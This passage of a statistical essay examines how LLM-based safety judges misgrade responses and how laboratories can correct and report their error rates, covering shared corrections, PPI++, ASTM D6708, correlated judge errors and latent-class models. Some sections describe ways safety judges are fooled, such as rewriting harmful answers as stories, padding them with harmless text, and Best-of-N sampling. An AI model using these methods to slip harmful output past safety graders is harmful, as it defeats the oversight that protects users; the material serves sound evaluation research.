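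Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the difference between the two values could be zero. This check gave a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the interval for the difference in J included zero for both judges. Gemma 3's true accuracy in mathematics was only 0.3 points higher than the other model's, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind with Mistral Large as the judge and 5.7 points behind with Gemma 4. Neither estimate's interval included the true difference. For Mistral Large, the interval for the difference in J ran from −0.25 to 0.02, which is far too wide to show that the two values are the same.

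Comparing only J also misses changes in sensitivity and specificity that offset each other. In engineering, Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen, and its sensitivity was about 6 points higher. The interval for the specificity difference excluded zero, but the interval for the difference in J included it. Both changes raise Gemma 3's score, so their effects on the score add up, though they partly cancel in J. The shared correction gave Gemma 3 a lead of 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2. Laboratories should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

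### What separate labels cost

PPI++ resists these failures because it computes each model's correction from human labels on that model's own responses. The labelled responses are a random sample of the model's output, so they contain the features that cause the judge's errors in roughly the same proportions as the full output. As the judge gets weaker, the slope λ shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies more on the human labels, whereas the Rogan–Gladen slope of 1/J grows without limit.

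PPI++ needs labels for every model. In mathematics, the shared correction used 430 labels, all from Qwen, while PPI++ used 215 from each of the two models. With Mistral Large as the judge, the PPI++ interval was 14.3 points wide, compared with 12.6 for the shared correction, but the small increase in width was worth accepting because the PPI++ interval contained the true difference. Labeling becomes harder with more models. If ten models shared 430 labels, each would have only 43. Giving each model 430 would take 4,300 labels, or about 143 hours at two minutes per label.

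Sharing error rates saves less than it appears to because, as Fiedler points out, a laboratory needs labels from each model to check whether sharing is justified.

### Safety judges and changes of style

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four safety judges on 100 responses, half of them harmful. A language model then rewrote the responses as bullet points, news reports or stories. A human annotator's labels for the rewritten versions matched the original labels almost perfectly, so the rewriting changed the style of the responses but not whether they were harmful.

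Bullet points made little difference, but stories did. The last two columns of the table below give the unsafe rate each judge would report for the stories, and that rate after a Rogan–Gladen correction using the error rates from the original responses. The true rate is 50%.

| Judge | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | J | Raw rate, stories (%) | Corrected rate, stories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
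| HarmBench | 88 → 64 | 78 → 86 | 0.66 → 0.50 | 39 | 25.8 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 → 30 | 90 → 96 | 0.40 → 0.26 | 17 | 17.5 |
| LLaMA Guard | 96 → 98 | 88 → 82 | 0.84 → 0.80 | 58 | 54.8 |
| WildGuard | 98 → 88 | 88 → 94 | 0.86 → 0.82 | 47 | 40.7 |

The old correction makes the scores from HarmBench and WildGuard less accurate. HarmBench's judge flagged 55% of the original responses, so the correction lowers its scores, including its score on the stories, where it flagged only 39%. Relying on J is risky, because WildGuard's J fell by only 0.04 while its sensitivity dropped 10 points.

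The samples are small. WildGuard's sensitivity, for example, fell because it missed six harmful responses instead of one. Still, these stories were not written to deceive a judge. When Eiras and colleagues added harmless text before and after the harmful content, WildGuard missed every harmful response.

### Attacks that find the judge's mistakes

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how judges perform when the attack, model and type of harm change. It applied five attack methods to four models and collected human labels for 6,642 responses. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the judges performed close to chance. For responses to direct prompts, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. These balanced accuracies correspond to a J of −0.10 and 0.16, compared with 0.66 for the same judge on the original responses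 in Eiras and colleagues' test.

Much of that gap comes from how the study selected responses. Humans labelled only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. The accuracies therefore apply to the hard cases and shouldn't be used as a judge's error rates on all outputs. The study reports that 1,437 of the labelled responses were harmful and 5,205 were harmless, but the percentages it gives for the two groups seem to be swapped. If the counts are right, only 22% of StrongREJECT's flags were correct.

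Some attacks make this selection worse. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 variations of a prompt and succeeds if the judge flags any of the responses. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000. With 10,000 independent attempts per prompt, the judge would raise at least one false alarm on about 63% of prompts, and the attack would appear to succeed on all of those. A calibration study with a few hundred safe responses could easily estimate this judge's specificity at 100%.

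*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the share of the judge's flags that humans confirmed. In the study's main example, this moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least successful. That share has to be measured separately for each attack, because it depends on how many responses are actually harmful. The correction also leaves out any harm that the judge missed.

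### Language

A correction calibrated in one language may fail in another. The joint tests by safety institutes found large differences between languages. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 each graded 3,150 responses from Llama 3 8B in ten languages. GPT-4o labelled about 3% of the English responses unsafe and 41% of the Swahili ones. Applying a correction calibrated in English to the Swahili responses would therefore mean using it on a new language and on an unsafe rate far outside its calibration range.

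The two judges mostly gave similar totals, but in Swahili GPT-4o labelled 88 responses safe and Claude labelled 111, largely because they disagreed about which responses were invalid. On 300 other responses, GPT-4o found 150 unsafe and human graders found 136. The paper reports only the totals across all languages for this second comparison, so a laboratory can't use them to calculate an error rate for Swahili.

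Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five judges parallel material in 25 languages, covering tasks such as question answering and translation but not safety. Agreement between a judge's verdicts in different languages was low, with kappas from 0.07 to 0.54 for yes-or-no judgments. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the judges saw only reference answers, which were all supposed to be correct, and kappa tends to be low when most labels are the same. For example, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers in one task but had a kappa of 0.14. The design also can't show whether judges accept wrong answers more often in some languages.

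Few studies check LLM judges in the languages where they use them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 papers mentioning LLM judges in a major archive of language research. Only 33 of those papers used them in multilingual or low-resource settings, and most of the 33 relied on a single judge.

### What laboratories can do

Labelling a random sample from every new model is the most dependable remedy, because it works even if nobody knows what has changed. However, it protects only the batch that was sampled, and showing that old error rates still apply requires many labels. A small sample can reveal a large shift in error rates but can't rule out a moderate one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, a laboratory would need about 290 unsafe responses from each model. If 2% of the new model's responses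 are unsafe, the laboratory would have to label about 14,500 randomly sampled responses to find that many.

Before anyone relies on a correction, the laboratories can test it by fitting it without some of the response sets and checking how well it predicts the human results for those sets. They should hold out a whole language, attack or source model at a time. In the earlier example with five Hindi and five English sets, leaving out one set at a time would keep both languages in the calibration data. A correction fitted only to the English sets would miss the human results for the Hindi sets by roughly 11 points on average, which is a much better indication of what might happen in a third language. Holding out whole groups requires more than ten sets, and it can't test the correction on an attack that nobody has invented yet.

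If a laboratory knows which feature affects the judge, it can reweight the calibration data to match the new batch. Similarly, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group and combining the results. In the fiction example, suppose half of the new model's responses are fiction. The judge flags 14% of the fiction and 25.4% of the rest. Correcting each group separately gives 36% and 24%, which average to the true rate of 30%.

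But J is only 0.25 for fiction, so the correction multiplies any error in the flagged rate by four. The calibration data must also include enough labelled fiction, since weighting can't make up for missing labels. Even when the data include every type of case, unequal weights reduce the effective sample size. In Bin Safi's human check, weighting reduced it from 99 labelled responses to about 59 for one model, and from 89 to about 33 for the other.

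Laboratories can also send outputs they recognise as unfamiliar to human graders. Disagreement between judges can help identify these outputs, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges agreed almost unanimously on some types of request and were still often wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on responses that the other three judges all got wrong. Referring only disputed responses would miss these shared mistakes, so humans should also label a random sample of the responses on which the judges agree.

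Bin Safi proposes a warning sign that takes less work to check: comparing how often each grader uses each label. Her original rule flags a grader that uses a label at most a third as often as another grader, provided the other grader gives that label to at least 10% of responses. The rule would catch the grader that found no compliance in 900 responses. It gave no warning on one of her four collections of responses, where the small graders also missed most of the compliance, because no grader's compliance rate reached 10%. For the same reason, it would usually give no warning to a laboratory checking a system against a 5% ceiling on compliance.

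## What happens when the size of the grading error is not known?

D6708 weights every response set by the standard errors of its two averages, then compares the remaining differences with those same standard errors. In the ten-set example, every average had a standard error of 2 points by construction. In a real study, researchers have to estimate the standard errors, and their estimates may be wrong.

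ASTM's 2008 edition states the assumption in a clause that extends the procedure to any two methods that purport to measure the same property. The clause requires a properly designed sample set shared by both methods, data with more than 30 degrees of freedom, and a standard error for each result that "is known". The 2024 edition replaces that clause with the proficiency-test rules described earlier, which derive the standard error from the method's published reproducibility. Its clause on investigative applications allows weaker data but still describes a regression with "known uncertainty in both variables". An exploratory AI study can therefore have fewer laboratories, but it still needs an error figure.

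Even with 30 degrees of freedom, an estimate of the standard error is rough. If a laboratory estimates it at 2 points, the 95% interval for the true value runs from 1.6 to 2.7. The chi-square test for set-specific bias treats the estimate as exact, so it fails too many studies. When grading error is the only source of disagreement, the test at the 95th percentile should fail 5% of studies. It fails about 7% with 30 degrees of freedom per method, and nearly 20% with five per method, which is what six results on a single response set provide.

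### Which conclusions survive

Suppose every standard error is wrong by the same factor. Doubling all of them divides every weight by four, which divides every CSS by four. The weights cancel out of the formulas for the constant and the factor, and the CSS values cancel out of the F and t ratios. Here is the ten-set example with three different stated errors:

| Stated standard error (points) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
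|---|---|---|---|
| Factor chosen | 1.288 | 1.288 | 1.288 |
| F for any correction | 65.8 | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| t₂ for a second term | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| CSS after correction | 31.2 | 7.79 | 1.95 |
| Chi-square test (threshold 16.92) | fail | pass | pass |
| R_XY (points) | 9.3 | 15.7 | 31.3 |

The laboratories choose the same correction in all three cases, but they reach different conclusions about the discrepancy that remains after it. If the true grading error is 2 points and they state it as 1, they will look for a set-specific bias that may not exist and publish a limit that is much too narrow.

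Overstated errors are more dangerous because they hide real bias. In the earlier example with five Hindi and five English sets, the judge was too lenient in one language and too strict in the other, and the CSS was 32.7. With a stated error of 3 points instead of 2, the CSS would be 14.5 and the test would pass. The Anderson–Darling statistic doesn't depend on the stated error, and it was already low enough to pass. The laboratories would conclude that their graders were noisy and might expect averaging more results to shrink the disagreement, but it wouldn't, because the disagreement is caused by the language.

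AI laboratories without an interlaboratory study can substitute the binomial formula or repeated runs of one judge for the standard error, but neither gives the size of the grading error. For a set of 200 responses with 30% unsafe, the binomial formula gives 3.2 points, which reflects chance variation in which responses are included. Both methods grade the same responses, so the formula can greatly overstate the grading error. Rerunning one judge measures only repeatability. At a temperature of zero, the reruns may all agree, which gives a standard error of zero and a chi-square test that almost no correction could pass.

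### When one method's error is wrong

Misestimating the error of only one method changes the ratio between the two errors used in the fit, and the slope of the fitted line depends on that ratio. According to the documentation for the statistics program JMP, the fit approaches ordinary regression of Y on X when the error in Y is very large compared with the error in X, and it is equivalent to regressing X on Y when the ratio of Y's error to X's error is zero.

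The ratio makes little difference in the ten-set example, where the correlation is 0.99. The last column below leaves the spread of each method's results unchanged but lowers the correlation to 0.8, which still passes D6708's correlation check with ten sets.

| Human error variance ÷ judge error variance | Slope, correlation 0.99 | Slope, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.190 | 0.962 |
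| 4 | 1.197 | 1.073 |
| 1 | 1.205 | 1.258 |
| 1/4 | 1.211 | 1.419 |
| 0 | 1.215 | 1.503 |

A ratio of 4 means that the standard error of the human averages is twice that of the judge's. A laboratory that inverted the ratio would use 1/4 and, for a judge's result of 50%, would predict a human result of 67.9% instead of 60.1%. With the higher correlation, the same mistake changes the prediction by only 0.3 points.

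### Scatter that isn't grading error

Standard errors of 2 points are too small to explain a correlation of 0.8 between sets that range from 5% to 50%, so most of the scatter would have to come from set-specific bias. Statisticians call this equation error, because even the true values don't fall on the line.

*Bivariate line fitting methods for allometry* (Warton, Wright and colleagues, 2005) illustrates equation error with the brain and body masses of 62 mammal species. Humans have unusually large brains for their body mass, and weighing more humans wouldn't move them closer to the line. Repeated measurements can reveal measurement error but not equation error. The data also can't show which variable the equation error belongs to. Humans could equally be described as having unusually small bodies for their brains, and the appropriate description depends on what the line is for.

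Carroll and Ruppert (1996), in *The Use and Misuse of Orthogonal Regression in Linear Errors-in-Variables Models*, argue that analysts often ignore equation error when they fit lines of this type, which typically makes the slope too steep. The fit treats all the scatter as measurement error, divided between X and Y in the stated ratio, so it overestimates the error in X and overcorrects the slope for it.

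For example, suppose the true slope is 1.2, the judge's true rates vary about as much as in the ten-set example, and both methods have standard errors of 2 points. Human results also deviate from the line because of set-specific bias. These are the slopes that a very large study would find:

| Standard deviation of set-specific bias (points) | D6708's fit | Ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
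| 5 | 1.26 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.46 | 1.18 |

A 5-point bias is already enough to put the line that allows for error in the judge's results further from the truth than the regression that ignores that error. More response sets wouldn't help. If the judge caused the bias instead of the humans, D6708's fit would be too flat, with a slope of about 1.14.

Widening R_XY to allow for set-specific bias doesn't change the slope. A laboratory that wants to predict human results could instead add the estimated variance of the bias to the human error variance and refit the line. In the example, this would bring the slope back to 1.2. Ten sets give a poor estimate of that variance, so it would make sense to try several values and see how much the slope changes.

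### Six laboratories with one judge model

D6708 divides the variance of a result by the number of laboratories, which is correct only if their errors are independent. Laboratories that run the same judge model will tend to make the same mistakes on the same responses. If the errors of any two laboratories have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over L laboratories is

Var = (σ²/L) × [1 + (L − 1)ρ]

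With six laboratories and a correlation of 0.5, the bracket is 3.5. The average is then about as precise as one from 1.7 independent laboratories.

The laboratories wouldn't notice the correlation between their errors from their results. In the ten-set example, a single result has a standard deviation of 4.9 points, so six independent laboratories give a standard error of 2 points. With a correlation of 0.5, the actual standard error is 3.7 points. But the shared half of the variance moves all six results together, so the results differ from one another by a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, and the laboratories would calculate a standard error of 1.4 points. The correlation would therefore make them more confident when they should be less confident.

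If the shared error varies between response sets, D6708 will treat it as set-specific bias. That is reasonable, because the error comes from the judge, and every laboratory that runs the judge will repeat it. Using six laboratories can still show how much the result depends on software and settings, but it can't provide six independent assessments of whether the responses are unsafe.

Repeated ratings from one judge have the same limitation. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open-weight models to decide whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. They used three prompts and collected ten ratings per item at temperature 0.7. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between ratings of the same item was 0.50 to 0.93, even after separating right answers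 from wrong ones. Ten ratings therefore carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. For the model with the most correlated ratings under the standard prompt, the formula gives a limit of 1.13 independent ratings, however many are collected. A judge that always gives the same label has a correlation of 1, so repeating it adds no information.

### Do different judge models help?

Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items. The reference label for each item was the majority view of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. By the formula above, the panel was worth 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, their answer was a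 little more reliable but still wrong about 9% of the time.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose between two responses in 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety preference dataset. The models agreed with the dataset's labels 71% of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.60, which makes the three judges equivalent to 1.37 independent ones. The errors of five smaller open-weight models had a correlation of 0.29.

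Evidence is mixed on whether judges from the same model family make more similar errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which covers product labels in online shops, reports an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. On RewardBench, a general benchmark of response pairs, Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between frontier models from different providers (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between frontier and open-weight judges was only 0.07. Mixing strong and weak models may therefore give more independent errors than mixing providers, although weak models make more errors.

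Every disagreement with the reference label counts as the judge's error in these correlations, so wrong reference labels inflate them. Suppose three judges are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, but 25% of the reference labels are wrong. The judges would match the labels 70% of the time, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.57. That is very close to the result for the three frontier judges on PKU-SafeRLHF. Wrong labels probably aren't the whole explanation, because a majority vote of such judges should match the labels about 74% of the time, and the actual figure was 68%. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found little change, but they used their ten open-weight judges, which were much less accurate. Kohli's result is less vulnerable to this objection because 100 people labelled every item.

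Counting several judges' votes on the same item as independent can also change the result of a significance test. In one category of RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 response pairs and tested whether ten judges favoured the better responses. The preference was significant in 79% of samples when every vote counted separately, but in only 52% when each pair counted once. AI laboratories can use the second approach without estimating any correlation if they combine the judges' votes on each response before calculating the uncertainty.

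### Human graders also make errors

Most AI studies use human labels as the reference, which treats their standard error as zero. This is unreasonable because people often disagree about safety.

In *CourtGuard* (2026), three people used one written safety policy to label responses from nine datasets, most of them built around a particular jailbreak. All three agreed on every response in two datasets but on only 64% in another. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from 1.0 to 0.475. An estimate of human error from the easy datasets would be far too low for the hard ones.

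In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) used GPT-4o to grade responses in 12 South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of the responses. The kappa between the judge and the humans was about 0.64, and agreement among the humans on a smaller subset was 0.67. The annotators' guidelines mirrored the judge's prompt, so a fault in those instructions could lead the judge and the annotators to the same mistake. The closeness of the two figures therefore doesn't establish that the judge was nearly as good as a person.

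Some disagreement comes from the rubric. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one human rater and the automated pipeline gave the same label to 72 of 105 responses, and agreement depended partly on how the rubric handled mixed responses. The paper also compares three prompt variants of the same judge, but agreement among them shows only how sensitive that judge is to wording.

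*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of LLM annotators gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of samples from BeaverTails, another safety dataset. The paper argues that human annotators would probably disagree more, because earlier studies found less disagreement among LLMs than among people on safety tasks. This is plausible, but LLMs would also agree when they make the same errors, so their disagreement is a poor guide to how often any of them is wrong.

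Human errors can badly distort a judge's estimated sensitivity when unsafe responses are rare. Suppose 2% of responses are unsafe, and humans catch 90% of those but wrongly flag 5% of the safe ones. The humans will flag 6.7% of all responses, and nearly three-quarters of those flags will be wrong. A judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, whose errors are independent of the humans' errors, will flag only 25% of the responses that the humans flagged. Its estimated sensitivity will therefore be 25% instead of 80%.

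The Rogan–Gladen correction with these apparent error rates gives 6.7%, the same as the human rate. The system would fail a 5% ceiling even though its true rate is 2%. PPI++ has the same problem because it also estimates the rate that humans would report. D6708 avoids this problem as long as the laboratories remember that it predicts a human result, not the truth.

### Annotators who can see the judge's label

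If annotators see the judge's label first, as some did in the multilingual joint test, their errors aren't independent of the judge's. The direction of the effect is easy to work out.

In the earlier batch of 3,000 responses, 1,000 are unsafe. The judge misses 200 of these and wrongly flags 100 safe responses. Suppose the annotators would label every response correctly on their own, but switch to the judge's label half the time when they disagree with it.

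| | Annotators can't see the judge's label | Annotators can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to humans | 1,000 (33.3%) | 950 (31.7%) |
| Unsafe according to judge | 900 (30.0%) | 900 (30.0%) |
| Discrepancy rate | 10% | 5% |
| Judge's apparent sensitivity | 80% | 89% |
| Judge's apparent J | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The estimated bias and the discrepancy rate both fall by half, although the judge is no better. If six panels all saw the same labels, their results would also move closer together, and the laboratories would underestimate the human standard error. Adding panels wouldn't reveal the problem. The organiser could measure it by hiding the judge's labels for a random half of the responses and comparing the two halves.

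### Estimating errors without correct labels

If nobody's labels are certain to be correct, a laboratory can try to estimate every grader's error rates from the pattern of agreement among them. Models that do this are called latent-class models because they treat the true label as an unobserved class. Dawid and Skene published the standard version in 1979. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes it as estimating the share of items in each class and a table of errors for each grader.

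The usual calculation starts with the majority vote as a provisional answer for each response. It estimates each grader's sensitivity and specificity from those answers, then uses them to recalculate the chance that each response is unsafe. It repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

Estimating the grading error from safe-or-unsafe labels on one collection of responses requires at least three graders. Three graders can produce eight patterns of labels, which provide seven independent frequencies. The model also has seven unknowns: the unsafe rate, three sensitivities and three specificities. Two graders provide only three independent frequencies for five unknowns.

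Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two graders can be enough if they grade two populations with different unsafe rates, because this gives six frequencies for six unknowns. A laboratory with one judge and one human panel could use ordinary requests as one population and jailbreaks as the other. But each grader must have the same error rates in both populations, and Bin Safi's results show that this condition can fail even between two types of attack.

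Both models also assume that the graders' errors are independent given the true label. On an unsafe response, for example, one grader's mistake must not make another's more likely. If this assumption is false, the models count shared errors as evidence that the graders are accurate.

Suppose half of all responses are unsafe and three judges each mislabel 20% of them. If their errors are independent, any two judges agree on 68% of responses, and the standard model can recover the 20% error rate. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, any two judges agree on 84%. But three independent judges with error rates of 8.8% would produce the same pattern of labels. Adding more unlabelled responses cannot distinguish these last two cases, and the standard model will always estimate 8.8%.

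*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption because LLMs share training data, benchmarks and alignment procedures. Without that assumption, the data can at best narrow the answer to a range, which is called partial identification. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) instead models the dependence between judges directly. This can help if the assumed form of dependence is right, but as the example of 20% and 8.8% shows, the labels alone may not be enough to confirm that it is.

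A more basic ambiguity is that the model fits the data equally well if "safe" and "unsafe" are swapped throughout, so an analyst has to decide which class is which. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* chooses the assignment that agrees with the majority vote. This is sensible if most graders are better than chance, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

### How latent-class models perform

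Zhang and Martinez tested the independence assumption by fitting a latent-class model to ten ratings per item from a single AI model. They compared the estimates with human labels for 42 combinations of AI model, prompt and dataset. The latent-class model that assumed independence underestimated the total error rate in all 42. Its 95% intervals for the rate of accepting wrong answers never contained the value calculated from the human labels.

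They then added one parameter for the correlation between ratings of the same item. This version generally needs at least five ratings per item. On the balanced half of the benchmark, its intervals for the false-acceptance rate contained the human-based value in 19 of 21 cases. But the average interval was 53 percentage points wide, compared with 4 for the model that assumed independence. An interval that wide is nearly useless for deciding whether a system meets a 5% ceiling.

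The improved model also performed poorly in simulations where the truth was known. With ten ratings per item and a correlation of 0.75, it estimated the total error rate at about 15% when the true rate was 25%, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 56% of the time. Correlations of that size were common in the real data. When the correlation reaches 1, the judge repeats itself exactly, so each item contributes only one distinct observation and a latent-class model can't estimate the error rates.

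Kohli found that majority votes by panels of different models were 22 percentage points less accurate in the main dataset than votes by independent judges with the same error profiles would be. The Dawid–Skene model and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap in any of the four datasets, even with access to the correct labels. This result concerns the labels of individual items, so it doesn't directly show how well the Dawid–Skene model estimates an unsafe rate. It does suggest that better methods of combining votes can't recover information missing from the votes.

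None of this evidence comes from latent-class models of safety labels. Zhang and Martinez's judges checked answers against a reference, and Kohli's main tasks were about the logical relation between sentences. Safety grading could be easier or harder for latent-class models, but Hossain and colleagues found highly correlated errors on PKU-SafeRLHF, so there is little reason to expect independent errors.

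A few trusted labels helped much more. When Zhang and Martinez revealed the true label for 10% of items, the typical error in the estimated share of correct answers fell from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points where the judge's J was positive, and from 27.3 to 4.0 points where J was zero or negative. These figures somewhat exaggerate the improvement, because they chose the revealed items so that their share of correct answers was close to that of the whole sample. The labels did not make the model better at classifying the remaining items.

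For their trusted labels, at least two annotators per item judged whether two answers matched, and a third settled disagreements. A safety laboratory would have to produce labels of similar quality for questions on which its own annotators may disagree. Having two panels label the same subset independently, without seeing the judge's labels, would at least show how much of the remaining error comes from the human annotators.

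## What should laboratories report, and when should they leave scores uncorrected?

D6708 goes from choosing a correction to calculating R_XY without trying the correction on new material. AI laboratories should add that test, because a judge's errors can change with the language, the attack or the model. A sensible order of work is:

1. Agree on what counts as unsafe, and write down the smallest bias that would change a decision.
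2. Have at least six laboratories per method grade the same response sets.
3. Choose a correction with D6708's tests.
4. Check its predictions on response sets held out from the fit.
5. Calculate and publish R_XY.

With 14 response sets, the laboratories could fit the correction to ten and hold out four. This is close to the split NAAIMES suggests as a starting point for tuning the prompts and settings of a model under test, which uses 70–80% of items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. NAAIMES describes tuning on the final data as "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in such work. The same applies to judges, so if the laboratories rewrite the judge's prompt after seeing the held-out sets, they need new held-out sets.

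The held-out test compares averages, so R_XY, which applies to two single results, is the wrong limit for it. In the ten-set example, R_XY is 15.7 points, but the human average for a new set should fall within about 6.4 points of the prediction 95% of the time. An average 10 points from the prediction would be a warning, even though two single results could easily differ by that much.

A few held-out sets can reveal only large failures. If the laboratories in that example fit the factor without the three highest-scoring sets, they get 1.335, which overestimates the human results for those sets by 4.4, 0.1 and 5.7 points. Using a factor in place of a line with a positive constant would produce such overestimates, but grading error could also explain them.

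### A reporting statement

The statement below is for an invented system. The company that built it may release it only if human graders would find fewer than 5% of its responses unsafe.

- Result: the judge rated 4.2% of 2,000 responses unsafe. The corrected figure is 5.7%, and the 95% interval for a single human panel's result runs from 2.4% to 9.0%.
- Correction: proportional, human result = 1.35 × judge result. The laboratories had decided beforehand that a bias under 0.5 points wouldn't matter at a 5% unsafe rate.
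- Between-methods reproducibility (R_XY): 3.3 points at this level. The tests found no set-specific bias.
- Study: six laboratories per method and 14 response sets, ten for fitting and four held out. The largest error on a held-out set was 1.1 points.
- Graders: judge model Example-2, version of 14 August 2026, at temperature 0 with prompt 3.1; human panels with rubric 2.0, blind to the judge's labels. The appendix contains the prompt and the rubric.
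- Range of validity: English chatbot responses with judge results from 1% to 20%. The correction doesn't cover agents, other languages, or other versions of the judge or its prompt.

Laboratories should report the second and third lines together. The *Standard Practice for Statistical Assessment and Improvement of Expected Agreement* requires any statement of R_XY to describe the correction it is based on. The raw score must also appear, so that readers can replace the correction if a later study finds a better one.

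For a judge that gives pass or fail labels, Fiedler recommends also reporting its sensitivity, specificity and J, each with a confidence interval. Under his checklist, laboratories state whether the human labels came from the same model as the score and which kinds of randomness the intervals include. The second item matters because many intervals leave out differences between laboratories.

The exact version of the judge matters because it may become unavailable. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group that tested in 2026 whether language models steer homebuyers by race, calls the risk that a provider will withdraw the judge model a significant operational problem. NFHA asks for documented procedures for replacing the judge. Laboratories that keep their labelled response sets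 can run a new judge on them. NAAIMES adds that evaluators should record the provider as well as the model, since two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

### A release decision that the correction doesn't settle

The system in the statement has a raw score under the 5% ceiling and a corrected score over it. A company that looked only at these two percentages would conclude that the correction had changed the decision from release to no release.

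The raw score of 4.2% was too low, but the interval around the corrected score doesn't show that the system is over the limit. Single results from each method have a standard deviation of 1 point in this example, so R_XY is 1.96 × √(1 + 1.35²), or 3.3 points. If a regulator had its own panel grade the same 2,000 responses, the panel would have about a one-in-three chance of reporting less than 5%.

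More judge runs would help a little. If six laboratories ran the judge and averaged 4.2%, the 95% interval for the average human result would be 4.6% to 6.8%, which still includes the 5% ceiling. Human grading could settle the question, but if panels kept averaging 5.7%, the company would need nine of them before the interval excluded 5%. Grading for all nine would take 600 hours at two minutes per response.

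So the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The company can't release the system yet if it must show that the system is below the ceiling, but it can if a regulator must show that the system is above the ceiling. Before anyone sees a score, the release rule should specify who has this burden and whether the rule refers to one panel or to an average over several. For a safety limit, I think the burden should fall on the company.

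That rule is hard to meet when graders are inconsistent. The upper end of the interval would fall below 5% only if the judge's raw result were under about 1.3%. If a clearer rubric and a more consistent judge halved both standard deviations, a raw result of 2.4% would be low enough. In this example, the company would gain more from reducing the disagreement between graders than from estimating the factor more precisely.

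### When to leave scores uncorrected

One reason to leave a score uncorrected is that the bias is too small to matter, but a non-significant test doesn't show this. Suppose a bias of 2 points would matter and a study estimates the bias at 0.6 points. If the 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 1.4, the laboratory can publish the raw scores with that estimate. If it runs from −1.8 to 3.0, the laboratory needs more response sets or more laboratories before it can say the bias is small.

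Correcting a small bias can also make a score less accurate, because the correction has its own errors. Fiedler cites Greiner's 2003 finding that a Rogan–Gladen estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw score. The example below uses the earlier judge, which has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, with 300 human labels and 2,700 other responses. The typical error below is the root mean square error, which combines bias and random error.

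| True unsafe rate (%) | Bias of raw score (points) | Typical error, raw (points) | Typical error, corrected (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −1.25 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 40 | −5 | 5.1 | 2.6 |

The correction halves the error at 40% and makes it more than half as large again at 25%.

If the two methods correlate too weakly to pass D6708's check, no correction will make one a good predictor of the other. The laboratories should first find out whether the response sets were too similar. If so, testing a wider range of sets may be enough. If both methods separate the sets clearly but order them differently, they are probably measuring different things. Reading the responses the methods disagree on should show whether the rubric is ambiguous. If the graders share a clear rubric and several human panels agree on an order but the judge still gives a different one, the laboratories should replace the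 judge.

Laboratories should respond differently when the bias varies systematically between sets. For the five Hindi and five English sets described earlier, the average correction was wrong in both languages. The laboratories could try to fix the judge's prompt, run a separate study for each language, or have people grade the language where the judge does worse. Until they do one of these, they should publish raw scores for each language separately, because a combined score would depend on how many responses came from each.

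When J is low, the correction magnifies every error in the judge's measured error rates. A judge can have a low J even if it agrees closely with humans. If 3% of responses are unsafe, a judge that passes everything agrees with perfect labels 97% of the time but has a J of zero. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tests 21 judges and criticises the common practice of validating judges by exact agreement, which doesn't account for chance agreement and overstates how well a judge can tell good responses from bad.

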